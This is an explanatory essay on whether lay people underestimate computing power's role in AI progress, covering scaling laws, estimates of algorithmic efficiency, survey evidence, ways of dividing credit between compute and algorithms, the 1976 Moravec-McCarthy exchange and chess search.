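# Why non-specialists may underestimate the role of computing power in AI progress

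## What does it mean to underweight computing power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, image generators and game-playing programs have improved quickly since about 2010, as their developers found better methods, gathered more data and carried out far more calculation. Specialists call the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI system *compute*. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024.

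A person underweights computing power when they give it less influence in an explanation or a forecast than the evidence supports. People outside the field may do this habitually, because they see a clever product, think of clever inventors and overlook the buildings full of chips. This idea is hard to check because it combines several different mistakes, and because most research on how people judge AI has been about other questions.

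### Compute, algorithms and data

The unit of compute is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point, such as the one a pocket calculator performs when someone types 3.2 × 1.5. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens a count of operations to a distance. Ten million operations are a fixed stretch of road, and the travel time depends on the vehicle. A faster chip covers the same road sooner. (People also use "compute" for the speed itself, in operations per second, which causes some confusion.)

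*Training compute* is the computing power developers use to build a model, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the training examples. *Inference compute* is the computing power they or their customers use each time somebody runs the finished model. A single use takes far less computing power than training, but the total can be large for a popular chatbot. Published training figures usually cover only the final run and leave out earlier experiments and failed attempts.

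An *algorithm* is a method of calculation, and a better one can save a lot of work. Someone looking up a name in a thousand-page telephone directory may have to turn every page if they start at page one, but they need only about ten looks if they open the book in the middle, discard the wrong half, and repeat the process with what remains. *Data* are the examples a model learns from, and both their quality and their number matter.

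Researchers use *effective compute* to put hardware and method on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines it in a newsletter post as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, a laboratory with unchanged chips has tripled its effective compute. The measure is rough. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation that relies on it, includes the caveat that it neglects many features of algorithmic progress.

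Compute has grown so much that specialists measure its growth in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. A city of a million people is three orders of magnitude larger than a village of a thousand. Specialists describe the pace of growth by its *doubling time*. A quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year and about a millionfold in ten. Shortening the doubling time by one month, to five, makes the ten-year growth sixteen times larger, or nearly seventeen-millionfold.

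Few people have an intuitive sense of such numbers, and even an article about misjudging exponential growth can get them wrong. In the University of Kansas' article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024), the business scholar Nathan Meikle asks whether the reader would prefer a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and values the penny at "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct sum is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

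### Three mistakes that are easy to confuse

People can underweight computing power by giving it too little credit for past progress (the *credit error*), by expecting its supply to grow more slowly than it will (the *growth error*), or by expecting too little improvement from a given increase in it (the *returns error*).

Estimating compute's share of past progress is different from predicting how much more compute will help or how fast compute will grow. Suppose that performance rises by a fixed step *b* for every tenfold increase in effective compute. If physical compute grows by *c* orders of magnitude a year, and the efficiency of algorithms by *a*, then performance improves by *b* × (*c* + *a*) a year. Compute's share of that improvement is *c* ÷ (*c* + *a*). This share doesn't depend on *b*, so a person may know it exactly and still not know how much the next tenfold increase will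 improve performance. The value of *c* over the last decade also doesn't determine its value over the next.

Suppose, with invented figures, that compute grew a millionfold over a decade while better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result a thousandfold. Compute then contributed six of the nine orders of magnitude, or two-thirds of the credit. Anna, who invests in chip makers, accurately forecasts the next decade's data centres and what they will deliver, but she believes that better algorithms produced nearly all the progress so far. She makes only the credit error. Ben has the history right but wrongly assumes that budgets for chips can't grow any further, which is the growth error. Carla accepts both the history and the forecast of compute, but she expects the next tenfold increase to make no noticeable difference. If it does make one, she has made the returns error.

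Specialists have for some time distinguished the growth of compute from its effect on progress. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes growing compute as an important contributor to past progress, and says developers will probably keep using vast amounts of it even if it starts to contribute less. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, asked about growth and effect separately. The median forecast gave a better than 75% chance that the trend of the time, a doubling every 3.4 months, would continue for ten years. On effect, 51.2% of participants thought unlimited compute would at least double the rate of progress. *Transformative AI and Compute*, with data up to mid-2021, found a doubling time of 6.2 months since 2012. Its dataset was incomplete, but it suggests that the experts had expected too much growth, whereas the growth error is to expect too little.

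The same group of respondents may also weigh compute differently when explaining past progress and when predicting future progress. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. In it, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's. The share who strongly agreed about better algorithms rose from 31% for the past decade to 53% for the next. A forecast that gives compute little weight is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster also gives it little weight in explaining past progress.

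The returns error is perhaps the easiest to make, because people can't directly see how much scale improves performance. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates an AI system's scale, which people can often infer from its price or version number, from a "scaling factor" that governs how effectively scale turns into success at tasks. Even users who know exactly how large a system is have to guess its scaling factor, and in the paper's model they may guess too high as easily as too low. Practitioners who see scores rise on standard tests, for instance, may assume the same gains on work that nobody has tested.

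### Ignorance or bias

Someone who has never heard that training compute has been doubling about twice a year will leave it out of their explanations. This is ignorance, and telling them the fact may correct it. A *cognitive bias* is harder to correct because it persists even when people have the relevant facts in front of them. It is also systematic, meaning that an observer could predict the pattern of errors, unlike people's scattered guesses at the number of sweets in a jar. The errors run in one direction, so estimates of compute's role would be too low much more often than too high.

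A systematic error can produce both overestimates and underestimates. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) describes an experiment that rewarded people for accurate beliefs. They predicted an AI system's success largely from how hard a task seemed for humans, which should make them too hopeful about tasks that humans find easy and too doubtful about tasks that humans find hard.

Persistence is the hardest property to demonstrate, and much of the evidence about lay people does not show it. For the doctoral dissertation *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) asked 213 American adults in September 2017 when computers would manage various tasks, four of which computers had already managed. The median answer for beating a professional poker player, which a program had done that year, was 2020. For identifying types of cancer, which Meikle dates to 2016, it was 2030. The medians for all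 four tasks were in the future, so the error had a clear direction, but the participants may just have missed the news. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) has the same limitation. It reports a poll of 2,052 American adults in which only 54% believed that AI could play chess at a human level, a quarter of a century after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

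Experiments on exponential growth come closer to a proper test, because participants are told the starting amount and the growth rate and so lack no relevant fact when they estimate the result. Meikle's review of the earlier literature reports that people persistently guess too low, whether the subject is pollution or retirement savings and whether the numbers come in tables, graphs or stories. This *exponential growth bias* has all the features of a bias. The experiments establish that people are weak at judging growth curves, but whether this weakness governs how they think about AI hardware has to be shown separately.

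According to the University of Kansas, Meikle and Bonner found in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, the published successor to the dissertation, that people reject the unwelcome implications of rapid technological progress even when they predicted the rate themselves. This looks like *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to reach the conclusions one prefers, since missing information or disbelief in the growth can hardly explain it.

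The cleanest way to separate ignorance from bias is to ask people a question, teach them the relevant facts, and ask again. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes a similar classroom study, in which 13% of students blamed faulty output on the training data before they had trained a language model themselves, and 38% did afterwards. Ignorance was evidently part of the reason so few blamed the data at first. The study doesn't show that the remaining 62% were biased, since some of them named other reasonable causes, such as the wording of the prompt or the randomness in a model's replies. The students were also explaining mistakes, which is a different task from explaining a decade of progress. A study with the same design that asked about compute instead of data would be useful.

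### Whose judgement?

Non-specialists vary widely in how likely they are to have encountered the facts. Researchers have often polled the general public, mostly about awareness and attitudes. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8% named robots or science fiction. People think first of the products they encounter, but their answers don't show what they believe made those products good.

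Educated lay people, such as journalists, civil servants and scientists from other fields, follow AI without working on it. They probably matter most for policy, but studies rarely single them out. *Superforecasters* are generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions in tournaments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they underpredicted AI systems' scores on difficult tests in a 2021 contest and again in a follow-up, and that AI experts underpredicted by even more. Because those forecasts were of test scores, a low forecast could come from any of the three errors about compute or from underrating algorithms.

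Surveyors have asked AI researchers more directly about compute than any other group, but researchers are not lay people and serve mainly for comparison. Pew Research Center (2025), for example, surveyed 5,410 American adults alongside a sample of AI experts. A gap between the public and experts shows that they disagree, but not which group is wrong. In a second study, Meikle asked lay people when a machine would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2040, against 2045 in an earlier survey of experts, and for a 90% chance it was 2055, against 2075. He had predicted that lay people would give later dates. The result counts against the view that the public expects too little of AI, although people can expect rapid progress and credit all of it to brilliant ideas. Expert opinion also changes, which makes it a less stable standard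 for comparison. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that researchers' collective date for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys only a year apart.

### What a direct test would look like

Nobody appears to have published a study that asks lay people to divide the credit for AI progress and compares their answers with measurements. A simple version would show participants what a leading chatbot could do in 2019 and what one can do now, explain the terms, and ask them to distribute 100 points between more compute, better algorithms and better data. Beforehand, researchers would tell a random half of them how fast all three have improved. If the informed half gave compute a share in line with the measurements and the other half gave it too little, the problem would be ignorance.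 If both halves gave it too little by a similar margin, bias would be the better explanation. Separate questions about how much compute will grow, and how much a tenfold increase would help, would detect the growth and returns errors.

The surveys of AI researchers show how the wording of a question can cause problems. Gelles and colleagues had respondents rate their agreement with each cause separately, so a respondent could strongly agree with all five and never weigh one against another. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower progress would have been if only half as much of an input had been available over the past decade. So many respondents answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question. If professionals misunderstand it, lay people will too. The list of inputs also included funding separately from the falling cost of computation. Laboratories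 obtained more compute partly through cheaper chips and partly by spending more on them, so a respondent who credited funding may have been crediting compute.

The other difficulty is that the contributions of computing power and algorithms are often not independent, so credit can't be divided as simply as in the invented case of six orders of magnitude against three. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small scale of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute. Part of the gain from the better algorithm existed only because the compute had grown, so no single way of dividing the credit is correct. A fair test would have to set a range of defensible shares for compute and count an answer as underweighting only if it falls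 below that range.

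## How much of AI progress has come from computing power?

To show that non-specialists underestimate compute, we first need to know how much it has contributed to AI progress. Specialists broadly agree on how fast training compute has grown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the rate at about fivefold a year for the models that use the most. Specialists agree much less on how much improvement this growth produced, and published estimates of compute's share range from about 30% to about 90%. Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers chose to measure.

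### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size and data. Researchers usually measure a language model's error by its *loss*, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next in a text. Kaplan and colleagues published the first large-scale scaling laws for language models in 2020. They found that loss falls approximately as a power law, as the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) recounts. This means that every tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about the same percentage, however much compute the developer starts with.

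If error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, doubling compute cuts the error by about 3%. A 5,000-fold increase, or just over twelve doublings, would cut it by about 35%, and halving it would take about a million times the compute. A single doubling achieves very little, but compute has doubled so many times that it matters.

The exponent varies with the data and the method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 after subtracting the loss that no model could remove. With that exponent, a 5,000-fold increase in compute would cut the removable loss by 55%. Loss is also only a proxy for what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that scores on standard tests follow a rough S-curve as compute grows. Scores stay low while the test is too hard, climb steeply,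 and level off near the top. A modest cut in loss can take a model from failing most of a test to passing most of it.

Hoffmann and colleagues corrected Kaplan's formula in 2022, in work that specialists call Chinchilla after the model it produced. Their version is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of *parameters* (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

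With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues had favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the Chinchilla analysis by Hoffmann and colleagues found that smaller models trained on much more text reached a lower loss with the same compute. Their rule is to increase model size and text in roughly equal proportion, so a developer with four times the compute should double both. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the new rule cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the frontier models of the time. Researchers count this saving as algorithmic progress, although developers only had to divide their compute differently between model size and text.

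### Long records in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields, going back to 1957 for chess. For each field, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power and calculated how much of the variation in performance the line explained.

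| Field | Change with ten times the compute | Variation that compute explains | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 more rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 more rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | about a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 more points out of 100 for matching the real structure | 87% | 5 |
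| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

The effect per unit of compute was tiny. In a second version of the calculation, a 1% increase in compute was associated with an improvement of between 0.02% and 0.11%. The total effect was large because compute grew so much. The US weather agency, NOAA, had nearly a trillion times as much in 2017 as in 1956.

Some of these figures are much better founded than others. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable compute figures in only five. They planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too few or looked wrong. Drilling also gets harder as companies exhaust the easy sites, so the researchers removed the time trend from BP's results before fitting the line, and the 85% is a share of the variation that remained. Weather forecasting and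 oil exploration rely mainly on simulating physics, so they are weaker evidence about AI.

The share of variation that compute explains is also different from the share of progress it caused. Programmers improved their methods over the same decades that hardware improved, and a line fitted to compute picks up the effect of anything else that rose alongside it. Thompson and colleagues cite a test which found that a modern chess program could have played at the world champion's level on a 1994 desktop computer, so better methods clearly mattered more than the leftover 12% suggests. They partly accept this point, since they credit compute "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". To show that compute was a cause at all, they note that NOAA tests whether a longer calculation improves its forecasts before it gets money for a bigger machine. That is good evidence that compute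 helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of compute from the effect of the methods that came with it.

In Go, the 49% figure may understate the importance of compute. Go programs used nearly twice as much compute each year. At 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, that growth would add about 71 points a year. The average rise was 84 points a year, over a somewhat longer period. Compute could therefore account for most of the upward trend, even though programs with similar compute varied widely in strength.

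Researchers can separate the effects of better methods and better hardware by running new programs on old hardware and old programs on new hardware. Ho and colleagues (2024) describe such a test by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a large set of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019, so methods and hardware had contributed about equally to progress in that field.

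### Comparing language models with one another

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) asked why some language models outperform others. They compiled the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They fitted a formula in which a model's score depends on its compute, release period, developer, and a remainder specific to that model. The release period represents methods shared across the field, while the developer represents in-house know-how, the "secret sauce" of the title.

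The answer depends heavily on which models one compares. Across all 809 models, computing power explained 32% of the variation in scores and company-specific effects explained 14–18%. Nearly half the variation was particular to individual models. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences to computing power.

The frontier figure comes mainly from two models. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the best score in the first year of the data, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best in the last nine months. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, while shared improvements in method made each unit of compute only 7.5 times as effective. These increases are 3.7 and 0.9 orders of magnitude, so compute accounts for about 81% of the two combined.

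This comparison probably exaggerates compute's share of the field's progress, because Llama 2 wasn't the strongest model of its day. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months before Llama 2 came out in July 2023. At fivefold growth a year, frontier compute would have grown about thirteenfold between Llama 2 and the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, far less than the 5,000-fold difference between the two models. With thirteenfold growth in compute and the same 7.5-fold gain from methods, compute's share would be about 56%.

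The amount of compute used to train GPT-4.5 is uncertain. Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimates for large proprietary models, which put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest training runs have likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. When the researchers left out all the website's estimates, compute remained the main source of gains at the frontier. They had also initially excluded *reasoning models*, which use extra inference compute to work through a problem before answering. When they added the ten for which they had data, frontier progress appeared to depend less on training compute, though compute was still the largest driver.

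Better methods contributed far more to progress below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers' models, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when smaller developers are included. Someone who notices that a free model on a laptop now does what once took a data centre is mostly seeing the effect of better methods, and sees much less of the effect of compute than someone who follows record scores.

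### How fast have methods improved?

Algorithmic efficiency growth is much harder to measure than compute growth. Ho and colleagues (2024) collected published results for more than 400 language models on standard bodies of text and were able to use 231 of them. They started from Hoffmann's formula and represented better methods by letting the effective numbers of parameters and tokens grow by a constant percentage each year. After comparing around 90 versions of this statistical model, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

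Algorithmic efficiency improved nearly threefold a year, which Gundlach and colleagues calculate as a 22,000-fold gain over the period. They estimate that physical compute grew by seven orders of magnitude over the same years, compared with a little over four for algorithms. Compute would then account for about 62% of the combined gain, measured in orders of magnitude, which is consistent with Ho and colleagues' conclusion that compute contributed more than algorithms.

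Later estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted one number for each model's capability and one for each benchmark's difficulty. This let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Their main method gives a sixfold gain in efficiency each year. Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, lists this and other estimates in the Epoch AI newsletter post on effective compute, where his own best guess is tenfold a year.

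Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, measured how quickly training compute falls over time among models that reach a given level of capability. His median result was a 16-fold fall each year, and his overall guess was 20-fold. The last column below shows how much of the progress each figure would leave to compute if compute grows fivefold a year.

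| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 47% |
| Ho's own guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 41% |
| Scher (MIRI) | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 35% |

The first two ranges are 95% intervals, and the last two are 80% intervals for personal judgements. The first range is wider than in the original paper because it uses updated data, and the second covers results for different families of models.

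The estimates differ partly because they measure different kinds of progress. The 2024 paper covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and measures loss on ordinary prose. The higher figures come from benchmarks and include some gains from *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Developers can choose training material that resembles benchmark questions, which raises scores more than it raises general ability.

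Catch-up estimates also include the effects of *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Published compute figures for a small model usually leave out the compute used to train the large one, so some of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from this uncounted compute.

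Scarce data also make it hard to estimate how fast efficiency improves. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Projecting that single comparison over a year would imply a 244-million-fold improvement in efficiency. Statistical models give less erratic estimates, but only because researchers assume a shape for the trend. Ho concedes that one of his papers assumed all laboratories were equally efficient at any given date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

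Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute suggests a figure near the low end of the table. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about the same training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but does substantially better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. From this and similar models, Ho derives a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Ho himself finds the high estimates hard to reconcile with the changes engineers have made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and their designs are fairly similar. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2.

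Gundlach and colleagues, who also ran the Transformer and LSTM comparison mentioned earlier, tried to find out where the gains had come from. They undid a small Transformer's improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Going from the LSTM to a modern Transformer reduced it 7.9-fold in total, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate reductions. Even with generous allowances for changes they couldn't test, the total was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

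They then trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute grew. In the revised version of their paper, the Transformer's advantage is 7.9-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from switching to the Transformer and from replacing Kaplan's rule for dividing a compute budget with Hoffmann's. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from all the methods together might be only 20-fold.

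The curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, because the LSTM experiments stopped short of 10¹⁷ FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in steepness by 25% in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the size of the total gain is less certain.

Josephson (2025) reports similar conclusions from another team in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Three improvements that help at any scale together reduced the computing power needed for a model with 165 million parameters by a factor of about 3.5, while published estimates of the Transformer's savings at large scale range from 10- to 50-fold. The team didn't test the Transformer's advantage at large scale, so its work supports the general pattern more than the exact curve.

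If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, then every increase in compute since the Transformer appeared in 2017 has widened that advantage without anyone inventing anything. The measured rate of progress then depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with one further refinement, called a mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

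### Where data fit

The compute figure already includes the quantity of data, because training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it is trained on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year on average. If compute grows fivefold over the same year, models need only double in size. A developer who added text without adding compute would have to shrink the model. If compute grew but the supply of text didn't, the developer would have to enlarge the model or repeat the same text.

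Improvements in data quality are usually counted as algorithmic progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) objects to giving that name to all progress that compute doesn't explain, arguing that most of it comes from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this idea by training small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025.

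At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text reduced the computing power needed 12-fold, and switching from the old recipe to the new one reduced it 3.7-fold. Making both changes reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate savings would give 44-fold, but the gains overlapped, as they did in Gundlach's experiments.

The result may not apply to frontier models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so its developers must choose its training text carefully, whereas a large model can also learn from mediocre text. They also argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable or within memory limits. An experiment with small models can't detect that value, and it doesn't settle whether to credit the improvement or the compute it let developers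 use.

### Dividing a shared gain

Better measurements would narrow these estimates, but they wouldn't produce a single correct share, because the share depends on which improvement comes first. Suppose compute grows 5,000-fold and a new algorithm doubles its efficiency at every scale, so effective compute rises from 1 to 10,000. If compute grows first, it raises the total to 5,000 and the algorithm adds another 5,000, so each accounts for about half the gain. If the algorithm comes first, it raises the total from 1 to 2, and compute accounts for the remaining 9,998.

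Counting in orders of magnitude, as before, solves this version of the problem because compute contributes 3.7 and the algorithm 0.3, whichever comes first. Compute's share is therefore 92%.

Effective compute doesn't help separate the contributions of computing power and algorithms when an algorithm's benefit depends on the amount of compute. Suppose a new algorithm cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at small scale and 20 at large scale, while the compute used grows 5,000-fold. Measured by the compute the old algorithm would need, effective compute grows by 5,000 × 20, or 100,000-fold (five orders of magnitude).

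| Counted first | Compute's contribution | Algorithm's contribution | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5,000-fold (3.7 orders) | 20-fold (1.3 orders) | 74% |
| Algorithm | 50,000-fold (4.7 orders) | 2-fold (0.3 orders) | 94% |

The two answers differ by a factor of ten. Developers get that gain only when they have both the extra chips and the new algorithm, so no measurement can assign it to one or the other. We also can't tell from history which came first, because chips and methods improved together in many small steps.

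A common compromise is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that averages a cause's contribution over all the orders in which the causes could have arrived. Here it attributes 84% of the gain to compute. Mertens and colleagues used this rule for the variation across their 809 models. Erdil and Besiroglu also used it in a study of image recognition, cited by Ho and colleagues (2024), and attributed 25–70% of the gains to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data. The rule treats the causes evenly, but it is a convention for splitting a joint gain and can't show how much each cause really contributed.

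On any of these accounts, a person who gives compute only 5% or 10% of the credit for the progress of language models has underestimated it. If compute grows fivefold a year, it accounts for about 35% of the gain under Scher's guess of 20-fold for algorithms, and 23% even at the top of his range, 200-fold. An answer of 40% is defensible, even though Mertens and colleagues would give compute twice as much for record scores. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, it would also be a mistake to think that the best inventions of the period would have been just as valuable on small computers.

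The 100-point survey proposed earlier would need to specify whether "data" means more text or better text, because points for more text should mostly count toward compute. A respondent who gives compute only 15 points but gives another 30 to the growing amount of text may have the proportions about right.

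## Did AI researchers misjudge computing power themselves?

For much of the history of AI, many researchers in the field, and not only outsiders, seem to have given computing power too little weight. Some of the evidence comes from critics within the field who were arguing against their colleagues, and the rest comes from those colleagues' own writing.

### Raw power in 1976

Hans Moravec (1976), then at Stanford University, blamed the slow progress of AI on computers that were about a million times too weak in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He based this figure on the human visual system, which he estimated performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as subtracting the local average brightness, each on a whole image of a million points. The PDP-10, a typical computer in the large AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so the visual system was 1.6 million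 times as fast. A separate estimate, based on how quickly 40 billion nerve cells can switch on and off, also gave a factor of about a million.

He compared AI with early aviation. Inventors with weak engines struggled to get off the ground, but "with enough power anything will fly". Engineers refined wing shapes most effectively once they had some bad aeroplanes to learn from. He thought researchers with powerful computers could similarly try crude methods, compare them and improve the best.

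Moravec also had a theory about why his colleagues disagreed. In the early days, he wrote, many of them suspected their machines were too small but hoped clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. Computers then improved tenfold every five years, and the results were still "embarrassingly sparse". He thought researchers stopped talking about the shortage because they could do nothing about it and feared that funders would think AI impractical. He also accused the most influential of them of "scientific snobbery". They wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, with laws of intelligence to discover, and looked down on problems of engineering and scale. Moravec gave no evidence for these motives, and in the same essay he promoted his own design for a computer with up to a million processors.

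Moravec's colleagues also had a good reason for doubt. Computers had become ten times faster every five years, or ten thousand times faster over two decades. Since that much extra speed had achieved so little, they could reasonably conclude that speed wasn't the main obstacle. Moravec replied that computers were still too slow by a factor of a million, but nobody could test this in 1976.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied to Moravec's essay within three weeks in a one-page note, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He also thought that existing computers could achieve it if programmed well enough. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known,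 and McCarthy called this "simply false".

McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own figures. If they were right, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to a single picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. Anyone with a brute-force solution to vision could therefore have shown that it worked by running it slowly on one picture. Nobody had done so, which suggests that researchers lacked ideas as well as fast computers.

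But slow computers can also prevent people from finding the ideas. The vision programs that eventually succeeded learned from huge numbers of examples. At two days per picture, a PDP-10 would have taken about 5,000 years to go through a million pictures once, so nobody could have used one to discover that this way of learning works.

McCarthy and Moravec disagreed less than it seems. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" in power. He was mostly making a claim about what is possible in principle, while Moravec was making one about what is quickest in practice. McCarthy kept his view for three decades. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He may be right, since nobody can rule out an ideal program that would think on a computer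 from 1977, but his view has been a poor guide to where progress would come from.

Moravec's forecast was also wrong. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain by about 1986. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he still held that AI improves at the pace that researchers get faster hardware, but he now expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. The most committed believer in computing power had overestimated how soon there would be enough of it, so specialists' mistakes about compute went in both directions.

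### How speed became strength in chess

A chess program looks ahead by considering each possible move, each reply, and each answer to that reply, then scoring the positions it reaches. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead four half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) means scoring about 1.5 million positions, and looking ahead six means scoring about 1.8 billion. Each further half-move multiplies the work by 35, so a computer must be 35 times as fast to look one half-move deeper in the same time. This is why playing strength rises by a fixed step each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, as in the chess records described earlier.

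Programmers soon found a way to skip most of this work. In *alpha-beta pruning*, the program abandons a line once it finds a reply that makes the line worse than a move it has already examined. At best, this doubles the depth the program can reach by examining the same number of positions. In that best case, pruning reduces the number of positions by a factor of about 600 in a search of four half-moves, and about 900 million in a search of twelve. Like the Transformer, pruning becomes more valuable as computers get faster.

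In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. According to McCarthy, beating a world champion in this way takes a speed of about 200 million positions a second. At that speed a computer can examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, which is enough for six half-moves without pruning and twelve with perfect pruning. (Real programs follow dangerous lines further and drop dull ones early, so their depth varies.)

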